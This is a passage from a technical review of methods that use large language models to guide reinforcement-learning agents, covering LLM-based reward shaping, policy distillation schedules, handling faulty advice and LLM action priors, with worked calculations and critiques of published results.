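This example reuses the ten-step route, with γ at 0.95 and a reward of 1 for the goal. A detour of 14 steps completes a useless subgoal at step 6, where the old subgoal's potential is 0.5 and the new one's is 0. The direct route completes no subgoal on the way. The table leaves out −Φ(s₀, g₀), which is the same for both routes.

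| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward for the goal | 0.95⁹ = 0.630 | 0.95¹³ = 0.513 |
| Left over from the change of subgoal | 0 | 0.95⁶ × (0.5 − 0) = 0.368 |
| Total with the published formula | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Total with the repaired formula | 0.630 | 0.513 |

The published formula makes the detour the better policy, so the claim is false for students whose subgoals change. A difference of only 0.16 between the old and new potentials would have been enough to make the detour better.

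The repair is to use the new subgoal in the first term:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

Now each state-subgoal pair appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes through every change, including those caused by replanning. This requires the LLM's score for (s′, g′) to stay the same when that pair becomes the starting point of the next step. LLMs don't always repeat their answers, so a program should store the score and reuse it.

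The repaired formula can make learning harder by penalizing the student for completing a subgoal. Suppose the score for "get the key" is 0.9 just before the pickup, and the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.1. Picking up the key then earns 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.9, or about −0.8. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential avoids this, because the potential then rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and the pickup earns about 0.15. If the subgoal was useless, the student loses the gain by the end of the episode.

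Hounwanou and colleagues' numerical test could not reveal the error because the subgoal never changes in it. The test also breaks the condition on final states by setting the potential to 1 everywhere. The best policy's value then comes out as 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the final state's potential discounted over two steps, and it should be 0. The best policy still happened to stay the same in this three-state example.

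Useless subgoals are common. When the team checked Qwen 2.5 14B on 20 MiniGrid tasks, its plans had an average of eight subgoals, 5.3 of which matched nothing in the hand-written solutions. The team also trained a student in a 6×6 version of the key-and-door room, but switched shaping off because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the paper doesn't show whether this kind of shaping speeds up learning.

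### Reading the stage from the state

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, avoid the mismatch by calculating the stage of the task from the state itself. Their method is for offline reinforcement learning, in which a student learns from recorded attempts and never acts in the environment during training. ChatGPT 5.0 receives the map of a maze and assigns every cell to one of K ordered stages. A program looks up the stage k of each recorded state and sets the potential at time t to

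Φ = −(t/T) × (1/k),

where T is the step limit. With T at 100 and γ at 0.99, a student that stays in stage 2 between steps 20 and 21 earns −0.004, and one that moves on to stage 3 earns 0.031. Each term uses the stage of its own state, so the sum telescopes even when the stage changes.

This matters because the plans contain errors. In ChatGPT's plan for the larger of two mazes, the third stage was a dead-end corridor. A student earns reward for entering it but loses that reward when it comes back out.

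However, the potential is not 0 at the goal, so a term of −γᴸL/(TK) is left over for a successful attempt of L steps. This does little harm in the mazes because shorter successful attempts still earn more than longer ones. The general guarantee would require setting the potential at the goal to 0.

In two small grid worlds, STO-RL and all three competing methods found the shortest path, and STO-RL needed fewer training iterations. The mazes with continuous movement were harder. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 trials.

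| Method | Smaller maze (UMaze) | Larger maze (Medium) |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded attempts themselves | 49% | 51% |
| IQL, a standard offline method | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation with the same LLM subgoals | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL, which learns its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

STO-RL uses IQL as its learning algorithm, so the difference between those two rows shows how much the new reward contributes. That difference is large in both mazes. The comparison with imitation is less clear. In the larger maze, imitation scored three points higher, which is well within chance, and STO-RL did only slightly better than the recordings it learned from. But STO-RL took fewer steps on average than imitation, 381 compared with 407.

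Gu and colleagues also tried plans from three other LLMs in the larger maze and report that success remained competitive, even though some of these plans also included dead ends. But the LLM had the complete map, and a shortest-path search on that map would give exact distances to use as a potential. The maze results are therefore good evidence for the shaping method, but they do little to show that it needs an LLM.

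### Changing the advantage and leaving the reward alone

*Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses LLM guidance to adjust the advantage that PPO calculates for each action. Before training, an LLM supplies subgoals and partial action sequences. A memory graph stores these together with the agent's own successful attempts. If the agent finds nothing useful in the memory for several episodes in a row, the system asks the LLM for a short new plan, showing it only what the agent can see.

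For each step, the system compares the agent's behaviour with a stored attempt and calculates a utility

U = estimated reward of the stored attempt × similarity of behaviour × overlap of goals.

PPO then replaces the advantage A with Ã = A + ξU, where ξ is between 0 and 1. Early in the key-and-door task, A is close to 0. If a step toward the key matches a stored plan, with U = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, then Ã is about 0.15 and PPO makes that step more likely.

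On FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid, the method learned faster than the alternatives but reached the same final return. On the key-and-door task, it also reached a higher final return than plain PPO. In layouts not used in training, it succeeded in 95.3% of episodes, compared with 97.0% for Zhou and colleagues' policy-teacher method, which queries its LLM far more often. The difference was not statistically significant.

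Nourzad and Joe-Wong argue that PPO's convergence guarantees still hold because the reward doesn't change. The best policy does stay the same, but PPO's updates follow the shaped advantage Ã. If a wrong action has an advantage of −0.05 and a utility of 0.2, then with ξ at 0.5 its shaped advantage is +0.05, and PPO reinforces it. Nourzad and Joe-Wong expect the utility to become negligible as the critic improves. But as a policy nears the best one, the advantages of the actions it chooses approach 0, so they won't outweigh a utility that stays the same size. To be safe, ξU has to shrink to 0 as well.

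*PGPO* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents that work over many turns. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, and turns the differences between these potentials into an advantage signal.

### LLM scores as reward for a simulated driver

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, added LLM scores directly to the reward, without the potential-based form. Their student, a DQN, drove on a simulated highway. It observed its speed and the time to a collision in each of three lanes, and it could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The environment's reward R favoured speed and penalised crashes. During training, Qwen3 14B or Gemma 3 12B also scored each action from 0 to 10, and the team rescaled this score to a value s between 0 and 1. After training, the student drove without the LLM.

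The team compared this with the DQN alone and with each LLM choosing every action. The table shows results after 50,000 training steps. Success means no crash, and speed scores of 0 and 1 stand for 20 and 30 metres per second.

| Driver | Highway: success / speed | Merging: success / speed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 89% / 0.68 | 73% / 0.74 |
| Qwen alone | 87% / 0.23 | 31% / 0.56 |
| Gemma alone | 91% / 0.07 | 75% / 0.14 |
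| DQN with Qwen's scores, added | 91% / 0.32 | 90% / 0.30 |
| DQN with Qwen's scores, averaged | 57% / 0.78 | 54% / 0.79 |
| DQN with Qwen's scores, centred | 80% / 0.70 | 74% / 0.73 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, added | 95% / 0.23 | 91% / 0.39 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, averaged | 99% / 0.26 | 98% / 0.34 |
| DQN with Gemma's scores, centred | 97% / 0.22 | 97% / 0.37 |

The paper concludes that the combined approach consistently falls between the DQN and the LLM, but several rows of its results contradict this. On the highway, the student trained with Gemma's averaged scores crashed less often than either the DQN or Gemma alone, and the student trained with Qwen's crashed far more often than either the DQN or Qwen alone.

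The differences between the three ways of combining the scores are hard to interpret, because the formulas describe nearly the same reward. The added version is R + s and the averaged version is (R + s)/2. Halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The centred version subtracts 0.5 and then rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling maps the full range of −0.5 to 1.5, the result is again (R + s)/2. Yet on the highway, students trained with Qwen's averaged scores succeeded 57% of the time, and those trained with its centred scores succeeded 80% of the time. The DQN baseline used a single random seed, and the study reports only one result for each combination. The 23-point gap may therefore be due to chance in training or in the LLM's replies.

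The evidence of overcautious driving is stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. Gemma's students were slow under all three versions, while Qwen's were slow under one and about as fast as the DQN, or faster, under the others. When Gemma acted alone, it never changed lane and drove close to the minimum speed, although it was prompted to drive at about 30 metres per second when safe.

Part of the caution may come from the reward's structure. The student collects a score at every step until it crashes, and with γ at 0.98, a steady score of 0.8 adds up to a discounted total of as much as 40. A crash forfeits all later scores, so the reward discourages risk even if the LLM rates fast and slow driving equally. The simulator also favours slow drivers, because the other cars pull ahead and leave fewer to hit. The scoring prompt gave the time to a collision only for the car's current lane, so the LLM could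 not judge whether a gap in the next lane made overtaking safe.

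## Training a student to copy the LLM's decisions

When an LLM supplies only rewards, the student still has to learn by trial and error which actions lead to them. If the LLM recommends actions, the student can copy them in every state, even before it has received any reward. Researchers have trained small policies this way for grid worlds, a household robot and network defence. Their results differ on whether the student can outperform its teacher.

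### The distillation loss

Zhou and colleagues call their method LLM4Teach. Its student minimises

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[D(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s))],

where θ stands for the student's parameters and L_RL is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's in state s, and E averages this over states. The weight λ sets how much copying counts relative to reward.

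D is usually the KL divergence, the sum over actions of π_T(a) × ln[π_T(a) / π_θ(a)]. Take a teacher that gives 0.8 to turning left, 0.05 to turning right and 0.15 to going forward, and an untrained student that gives each action one third. The divergence is

0.8 ln 2.4 + 0.05 ln 0.15 + 0.15 ln 0.45 = 0.70 − 0.09 − 0.12 = 0.49 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

If the teacher outputs only "turn left", the target is one-hot, with 1 for that action and 0 for the others, and the untrained student's loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Training changes each action's score in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. For the untrained student, these differences are +0.47, −0.28 and −0.18 with the soft target of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, and +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33 with the one-hot target. The soft target has no further effect once the student's probabilities match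 it, whereas the one-hot target keeps raising the probability of turning left until the other two actions have almost none.

A student in that condition has trouble learning anything else. In their 2025 study of CybORG, the simulated company network, Tholl and colleagues trained an agent for 80 episodes on single recommendations alone. The agent gave its first choice a probability of 99.96% and its second 0.03%, so it would try the second about once in 3,300 attempts. An agent that had learned from reward for 10,000 episodes gave its top two actions probabilities of 55% and 22%. Students trained on the LLM's probabilities averaged a reward of about 68 after the guidance ended, compared with about 59 for students trained on single recommendations.

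Soft labels also worked better in grid worlds. Zhou and colleagues compared soft and hard labels in a room with two exit doors, where a single recommendation doesn't show that either door would work. The student learned faster from soft labels, with no significant difference between those obtained from repeated queries and those obtained from token logits. Lee and colleagues also found soft labels better in a room with a gap between lava tiles.

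### Lowering the weight

The loss comes from earlier work that used trained agents as teachers. *Policy Distillation* (2015) trained networks to match DQN agents on Atari games and compared three losses, of which KL divergence produced the best students. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of copying with reward and let λ fall during training. Their student network was larger than its teacher and practised 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. The table gives scores after 10 billion frames, on a scale where 100 is human level.

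| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network without a teacher | 51.9 |
| Large student, λ fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
| Large student, λ from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 59.4 |
| Large student, λ from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Large student, λ from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 53.1 |
| Large student, λ from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |

With λ fixed, the student stayed close to its teacher and finished well below what the same network achieved without a teacher. Even a falling λ could do harm if it started high and fell slowly. The student here had more capacity than its teacher, whereas an LLM's student has far less, so these scores may overstate how much room the LLM's student has to improve.

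LLM4Teach lowers λ in three stages. In iteration i of training,

- λ = λ₀ − ki until iteration i₁,
- λ = λ_c, a small constant, from i₁ to i₂,
- λ = 0 from then on.

In the MiniGrid experiments, λ fell from 10 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, stayed at 0.1 for another 1,000 and then dropped to 0. For the untrained student above, copying adds 4.9 to the loss at the start of training and would add 0.05 in the second stage. On a task with coloured keys, this was the only one of four schedules that worked. Two others lowered λ from 10 straight to 0, over 1,000 or 2,000 iterations, and the third kept it at 0.1 throughout. The team explains that a student's policy becomes unstable for a while when the teacher's guidance is removed, and that a period of weak guidance helps it through. The method is sensitive to the schedule, so anyone applying it to a new task should expect to search for one that works.

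### Whose states the teacher labels

The average in the loss runs over states, so a designer has to decide which states the teacher labels. In LLM4Teach, the student acts and the teacher labels the states that the student reaches. Tholl and colleagues, in their 2026 CybORG study, had the LLM determine every action during the copying phase. They did this with a mask M, which is 1 for the LLM's recommendation and 0 for every other action:

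π_masked(a) = M(a) / Σ M(a′).

The agent therefore behaves exactly as the LLM would, whatever its own network computes. The network learns by minimising −ln π_θ(a_T | s), where a_T is the LLM's recommendation. The mask gives good behaviour from the first episode, which would matter on a real company network, but only the loss changes the student's parameters.

A student trained only on the teacher's states learns nothing about recovering from its own mistakes. If it copies the teacher correctly 98% of the time, it makes at least one mistake in about 30% of episodes on the 18-step direct path through the key-and-door room. It may then end up in a corner that the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the classic remedy.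 The teacher labels states that the student has visited, and the student trains on all the labels collected so far before acting again.

*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared labelling the states the student visits with labelling the states the teacher visits, in 1,000 random grid worlds with trained agents as teachers. Students trained on their own states needed on average a third as many steps to match the teacher. The advantage was largest for teachers that nearly always chose the same action, because they visit few states. *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several specialised robot controllers into one, and also got the best results on long tasks when the student generated its own training states.

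Labelling the student's states also takes many LLM queries. Early in training, many of these states come from aimless wandering. LLM4Teach collected ten episodes per iteration and used its teacher for 2,000 iterations. At 30 steps per episode, about what a trained student takes, that is 600,000 labels, some of which need several queries. Storing and reusing the answers would greatly reduce the number of queries, since many states share a caption.

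Copying on the student's own states may also never converge. Each update treats the visited states as fixed, although changing the policy changes which states the student will visit. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that copying without reward still converges if the policy is a table that gives every action some probability. But they constructed a case with reward in which the student's policy cycles forever, because the teacher can distinguish two states that look the same to the student. Lowering λ to 0 ends such a cycle, since the student then learns only from the reward.

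Using PPO on actions the teacher took causes a different problem, because PPO assumes that the actions in its data came from the student's own policy. Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, point out that a student may give the teacher's action a very low probability, and PPO's clipping can then suppress most of what the student might have learned from that action. They therefore train on the teacher's actions with a separate copying loss and apply PPO only to actions the student chose.

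Tholl and colleagues' 2025 version moved gradually from the teacher's states to the student's. Actions that the LLM didn't recommend kept a fraction c of their probability, and c rose in steps until the mask had no effect. The mask alone would weaken quickly. With 100 equally likely actions and c at 0.25, the recommended action has a probability of only 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.25), or about 4%. The copying loss must therefore teach the student to prefer that action before c rises. In earlier tests by the same group, masking alone led to good initial performance but a dip when the guidance ended, while the copying loss alone led to poor initial performance. Combining them avoided both problems.

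### LLM4Teach in grid worlds and a simulated house

Zhou and colleagues made four versions of the key-and-door task. In SimpleDoorKey, the agent must find a key and unlock the exit. LavaDoorKey adds deadly tiles, ColoredDoorKey requires a key that matches the door, and DivergedDoorKey has two exits. The teacher, ChatGLM-turbo, chose among five ready-made options. These options are capable programs; for example, "go to" plans a path with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and "explore" scans the room row by row.

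A fifth task used Habitat, a simulator for household robots. The robot had to drive to a table without collisions and pick up an object, using a depth camera and a seven-joint arm. The teacher, Vicuna 7B, chose between two options, navigating and picking, which the team had trained separately in ten environment variants each. The student had 10 million parameters.

The table shows final success rates over 1,000 test runs for each grid-world task and 100 for the robot. "Options without an LLM" is a hierarchical learner that has the same skills but must learn on its own when to use them.

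| Task | LLM choosing options | Options without an LLM | PPO from scratch | LLM4Teach student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 100% | 96.0% | 10.1% | 96.4% |
| LavaDoorKey | 54.6% | 85.1% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| ColoredDoorKey | 46.8% | 95.8% | 6.6% | 94.0% |
| DivergedDoorKey | 37.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 93.1% |
| Robot: navigate and pick | 62% | 12% | 0% | 69% |

The student did much better than its teacher on the three harder grid-world tasks. In ColoredDoorKey, Zhou and colleagues report an average return of 0.52 for the LLM alone and 0.77 for the student. The student learned from reward that the key must match the door, a rule the LLM lacked.

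Some of the teacher's failures may have come from the options rather than the LLM's choices. The team built all the options for SimpleDoorKey, which has no lava, so in LavaDoorKey a sensible choice by the LLM could still fail if the option didn't account for lava.

In the grid worlds, a learner with the options but no LLM finished about level with LLM4Teach. It was slightly ahead on two tasks, behind on one and practically equal on SimpleDoorKey. But it needed more than 10,000 iterations on every task, while LLM4Teach removed its teacher after 2,000, so the LLM improved learning speed more than final skill. PPO from scratch had neither options nor an LLM, so the gap between its 6.6% and LLM4Teach's 94.0% in ColoredDoorKey is weak evidence of how much the LLM helped.

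In Habitat, the same comparison strongly favours the LLM, 69% to 12%. Knowing that a robot should reach the table before picking something up apparently helped a lot. But with only two options, a programmer could have written that rule in one line, and the team didn't test such a rule as the teacher. The student scored seven points higher than its teacher, but with 100 test runs, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

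The student benefits from copying the options as well as the LLM. Its training target is a distribution over primitive actions, so it learns the route planner's turns and steps along with the LLM's choices. After training, it runs without the planner or the LLM.

### LVLM2P: a small weight that never changes

Lee and colleagues' method, LVLM2P, uses the same loss but keeps λ fixed. Gemini 1.5 Flash labels pictures of the states that the student visits. They tested the method on four MiniGrid tasks: passing through a gap in lava, avoiding moving obstacles, fetching a named object and going to a named door. They combined it with PPO and with A2C, an older policy-gradient method that doesn't clip its updates.

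On average, PPO needed 2.56 times as many environment steps to reach a given return without the teacher as with it, and A2C needed 2.86 times as many. In the lava task, PPO reached a return of 0.91 after 5,260 steps with the teacher and about 11,100 without it. The results come from three random seeds and a teacher that saw the whole grid.

These tasks are much easier than Zhou and colleagues' rooms. PPO learned the lava task even without the teacher, so the method only sped up learning there.

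The speed-up also depends on counting only environment steps. Each label takes two queries, so labelling each of the 5,260 steps once would take about 10,500 queries and save about 5,800 steps, or nearly two queries per step saved. That may be well worthwhile for a physical robot that a person has to reset after every attempt. In MiniGrid, where a step takes a fraction of a second, the student would finish sooner without the teacher.

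In the lava task, λ = 0.01 worked best, ahead of no guidance, and success rates fell as λ rose above 1. At 0.01, the untrained student's divergence of 0.49 nats adds only 0.005 to the loss. Such a small weight probably helps because the reward term provides little signal early in training, so even weak, consistent guidance has some effect. Once the student starts earning rewards, the reward term outweighs the guidance, which would make a schedule for λ less necessary.

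Zhou and colleagues started with a weight 1,000 times as large, on tasks where PPO alone hardly ever succeeded. The losses may be scaled differently, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a value of λ from one paper is a poor guide to another task. Czarnecki and colleagues found that learning can cycle when λ is fixed and the teacher sees more than its student. The setup with λ = 0.01 meets both conditions, though any such effect is probably small at that weight.

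### Network defence: 240 episodes of copying

Tholl and colleagues' 2026 study dropped the reward term. For 240 episodes, the LLM with the improved prompt chose every action in CybORG through the mask, while the student trained on the copying loss. The student then chose the actions itself, without learning anything more. It has 64,910 parameters, about 0.0008% of the LLM's eight billion.

The episodes in this study average 32 steps, so the copying phase needed roughly 7,700 LLM decisions. At the 3.69 seconds per reply that the group measured in 2025, these would take about eight hours, and probably longer with the more elaborate prompt. LLM4Teach still used far more labels.

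The student performed about as well as the LLM and better than PPO trained from scratch. To find out whether PPO would catch up, the team ran it ten times for 50,000 episodes each. Some runs overtook the copied student, but the average across runs did so only for short periods, after episode 23,000. The copied student's policy no longer changed, so its stable performance over the same 50,000 episodes, which the paper contrasts with PPO's, was to be expected. The fairer conclusion is that eight hours of copying produced a policy that PPO, averaged across runs, took more than 20,000 episodes to match.

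Training on the teacher's states didn't cause the compounding errors one might expect. This may be because the attacker determines much of what happens in CybORG, so a wrong action may not take the student as far from familiar states as a wrong turn in a maze would. The group also repeated the procedure on networks of 4 to 12 hosts.

The team then tried to improve on the LLM by continuing with reinforcement learning. When they gradually replaced the copying loss with reward, the student's performance fell until it met that of PPO trained from scratch. They made seven separate attempts to prevent this:

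| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra critic training on actions that the LLM recommended | Fell to PPO's level by about episode 2,000 |
| A critic from a PPO agent trained for 10,000 episodes | Fell at about the same rate |
| Twice as many critic updates during the handover | Fell at about the same rate |
| A faster-learning critic at first, then slower learning for both networks | Fell more slowly |
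| Reducing the LLM's influence by a constant factor instead of a constant amount | Fell more slowly |
| No further critic training after the handover | Dropped sharply between episodes 350 and 500 |
| The LLM's probabilities as the target instead of one action | Started lower and improved after the handover, but never reached the LLM's level |

None of them consistently beat the LLM.

### When a student can pass its teacher

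A student is most likely to surpass its teacher when the teacher's mistakes show up in the reward. This was true of the three grid-world tasks where LLM4Teach's student gained 36 to 56 percentage points. The LLM succeeded there in 37–55% of attempts, so a student that copied it would see many successes and many failures and could learn what distinguished them. It could not make that comparison if the teacher never succeeded. Bonetta and colleagues, whose students also overtook a vision-language teacher in some environments, found guidance most useful when it led the agent to high rewards it would not have found alone.

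Copying without reward usually reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues changed a trained teacher's preferred action in 25% of states. Students that only copied this teacher ended with 2 to 4 points, while those that also learned from reward reached about 6.5, close to the original teacher's score of about 7. But in *Policy Distillation*, students that only copied outscored their DQN teachers on most games, even with networks of the same size. Learning from the teachers' probabilities likely smoothed out some of the noise in their choices.

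When the teacher is already near the best possible performance, the student has little room to improve on it and can do worse. In SimpleDoorKey, where the LLM never failed, the student scored 3.6 percentage points lower. Lee and colleagues' teacher succeeded 96% of the time, so a student could have beaten it by at most 4 percentage points, and their claim is about speed.

Some PPO runs in CybORG scored higher than the copied student, so a ceiling on the score doesn't explain the failures there. Further training didn't reach those better policies.

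Tholl and colleagues suggest that the environment's reward favours a different policy from the LLM's, but this can't be the whole explanation, because their graphs measure performance by that same reward and the LLM's policy scored higher than the one that replaced it. An algorithm that maximised the reward perfectly would have kept the LLM's policy. PPO maximises something slightly different, though. In the 2025 setup, it trained on normalised rewards, with a bonus for randomness in the student's choices, and it normally discounts later rewards too. These differences could make a policy with a lower total reward score higher on PPO's objective.

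The critic is another possible cause. If the copied policy can expect a return of 70 from some state but the critic predicts 80, the LLM's action appears to have an advantage of −10, and PPO makes a good action less likely. The sharp drop with a frozen critic shows that the critic's predictions matter. Tholl and colleagues attribute that drop to states that never came up while the LLM was choosing the actions, which is a drawback of training on the teacher's states.

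Starting with a trained critic didn't help, but the critic could still be the problem. It had learned to predict the returns of a PPO agent, which behaves differently from a student trained to copy the LLM. A better test would freeze the student's policy after the copying phase, train the critic on that policy's returns until its errors stop shrinking, and only then resume PPO.

The graphs of the seven attempts also stop early, at episode 2,000, whereas PPO's average first passed the copied student's after episode 23,000. The results show that performance falls after the handover, but not whether it would later have recovered and exceeded the LLM's.

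The group's own 2025 results suggest a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning seems to have brought the student to about the same score in both studies, if their scores are comparable. With the older prompt, the LLM averaged a little over 50. Its student started at about 55, rose to about 68 once it learned from reward, and eventually levelled off at about the same score as PPO trained from scratch. With the new prompt, the LLM averaged about 70, and the student fell to PPO's level. The student therefore ended above the older-prompt LLM but below the new-prompt one, because better prompting had already removed the mistakes that reward could correct.

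Even a teacher that is better than its student in every respect can give advice that lowers the student's reward. Suppose a short route runs beside lava for six steps and earns 0.90, and a longer, safe route earns 0.85. The teacher never slips, so it takes the short route. A student that slips on 10% of those steps gets past the lava 53% of the time, so the short route earns it 0.48 on average. The student should take the long route, but the copying loss trains it to take the short one.

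Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) proved in *When to Follow the Teacher* that copying a stronger teacher can reduce a student's reward in this way, and that adding a reward term to the loss doesn't guarantee an improvement. They used language models as students. On mathematics problems, copying quickly improved a model with 1.7 billion parameters but then stopped helping. Reinforcement learning alone was slower and ended at a similar level on problems like those used in training.

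Further training can improve or worsen the student, so it makes sense to save its parameters when the copying ends and to test both versions afterwards. In CybORG, the saved version would have been the better one to deploy. It has 64,910 parameters and takes up about a quarter of a megabyte.

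## Handling wrong advice and deciding when to ask

A student that copies its teacher learns the bad advice along with the good. Annealed distillation lowers the weight on copying until the teacher no longer influences training, but the student may still have to unlearn the teacher's mistakes. Some methods limit the damage by changing what the student learns from the advice. Others have the student ask for less advice, which also saves money.

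### Copying actions from faulty advice

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) measured the harm from wrong advice by damaging an LLM's advice in known places. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the advice policy as a program in RLang, a small language for giving task knowledge to reinforcement-learning agents. The program defines features, such as "a key is directly ahead", and rules that use them, such as "if a key is directly ahead, pick it up". The researchers watched each program run and described any failures to the LLM, which wrote a corrected version. The easiest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six. The finished program then gave the advice without further LLM queries.

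A DQN agent first gets a warm start, which means it trains on the advice policy's successful episodes before learning from its own experience. The Q-network trains on these episodes with the usual one-step target plus a ten-step target, which carries information about the final reward back to earlier steps faster. When the agent begins to act, it chooses a random action with probability ε/2, follows the advice policy with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Over the first fifth of training, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

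This action warm start helped most on three MiniGrid tasks with keys and doors, where plain DQN stayed near zero for most of training. Kadkol and Wong then tested worse advice on one of these tasks, UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The LLM wrote a correct policy for this task that reads the simulator's full state and has eight sub-skills. The researchers replaced one or two of these sub-skills with random actions.

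Most students started with high returns because they reproduced the advice. Their returns then fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, students with one damaged sub-skill had recovered to only 0.4 to 0.7. A student with damage to two sub-skills, picking up the key and going to the box, reached about 0.2.

The collapse occurs because the Q-network was trained only on the actions that the advice took, so it rates those highly and has learned nothing about the others. Suppose that in a stored successful episode the damaged policy turned right when the box was straight ahead. The network may give turning right a value of 0.6 and moving forward a value of 0. When the student turns right and gains nothing, DQN lowers the estimate for turning right. Since each target depends on the value of the best next action, the estimates for the earlier key and door steps also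 fall, even though the advice there was sound. Kadkol and Wong explain that the new updates overwrite the copied behaviour before the student has learned to make up for the damaged sub-skill.

The training schedule may make this worse. In a run of 2 million steps, the share of actions from the advice policy falls from 25% to 2.5% by step 400,000, shortly before the collapse. The replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, so new experience has pushed out the successful demonstrations well before then. But the schedule can't be the whole explanation, because a run with the same schedule but a different warm start did not collapse.

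### Learning which states are promising

Kadkol and Wong's alternative, value warm start, keeps what the advice reveals about states and discards its choice of actions:

1. The advice policy plays 200 episodes, and the system keeps all of them, including failures.
2. A network learns to imitate the advice from the student's own observations, without the privileged information.
3. The imitator plays another 200 episodes. For every step, the system adds up the discounted rewards that followed, and a critic V(o) learns to predict this total from the observation o.
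4. The system copies the critic into the Q-network so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

The student therefore starts with no preference among actions, but it can learn one quickly. Suppose V is 0.60 at the student's current tile, 0.70 one tile closer to the box and 0.50 one tile further away. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.69 for stepping closer and 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.50 for stepping away. Both action values start at 0.60, so the student can tell the actions apart after trying each once, without any reward. The effect resembles potential-based shaping with V as the potential.

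Plain DQN stayed near zero throughout on UnlockPickup. Kadkol and Wong describe four of the five single failures individually:

| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Return of the damaged advice itself | Student with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
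| Going to the door | about 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Going to the box | about 0.2 | A comparable return only near the end of training |

Random actions do little harm when the agent is next to a door or a key, because it soon tries the right action. Reaching a box across the room by chance takes far longer. When two sub-skills failed together, most students still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest student, which had to learn to reach both the door and the box, levelled off at a return of around 0.6.

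Unlike action warm start, value warm start ignores the advised actions, keeps failed episodes, and learns from complete returns. The results don't show which of these differences prevents the collapse. Kadkol and Wong report no agent that explored with the advice but had no warm start, so some of the lead over plain DQN may come from the advice policy choosing up to a quarter of the actions.

Random actions are also a mild kind of error. The LLM's programs that worked from the agent's limited view failed more persistently, walking in circles or alternating between the same few actions. To imitate such faults, the researchers wrote bad, good and best advice policies by hand and tested them with action warm start. On UnlockPickup, the student with bad advice earned almost nothing until 500,000 steps and levelled off near 0.1, while the other two started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The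 researchers did not try value warm start with this advice. It would probably help little with a policy that always walks in circles, because V would be close to 0 everywhere, but at least the student would not have to unlearn bad actions.

### The LLM as a prior over actions

A student can also consult the LLM at every decision and let its own experience overrule the answer. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, treat the LLM's probabilities as a prior, the term in Bayesian statistics for a belief held before seeing the evidence. The learned Q values supply the evidence:

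π(a | s) ∝ p_LLM(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where ∝ means that the products are scaled to sum to 1. A large α keeps the policy close to the LLM, and a small α lets Q decide. The same policy maximises the expected Q value minus α × KL(π ‖ p_LLM).

The team approximated this by sampling five actions from the LLM. The agent chooses among them with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), and DQN's target takes its maximum only over actions the LLM proposes. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this reduces the choice from as many as 50 actions to at most five.

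On ALFWorld's pick-and-place tasks, Qwen 1.5 7B succeeded 19% of the time alone and 62% with the learned Q values. On tasks not used in training, success rose from 4% to 38%. In a cooking game where agents learned from recorded data, a standard offline method failed to deliver the salad after training on 12,000 examples, while the version with the prior usually delivered it after about 1,000. With 24,000 examples, however, the standard method scored 1.33, more than the 1.19 that the version with the prior scored with 4,000. The version with the prior was not tested with more than 4,000 examples, so it may learn faster but reach a lower maximum score.

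If the LLM gives the right action almost no probability, the agent's performance is likely to stay low. Suppose the right action has a Q value of 0.9 and a prior of 0.001, and a wrong one has a Q value of 0.5 and a prior of 0.999. The agent weights each action by its prior times e^(Q/α). With α at 0.1, the team's setting for the cooking game, the weights are 0.001 × e⁹ = 8.1 and 0.999 × e⁵ = 148, so the agent picks the right action only 5% of the time. The right action becomes the more likely choice only if its Q value is higher by more than α ln(0.999/0.001), or 0.69.

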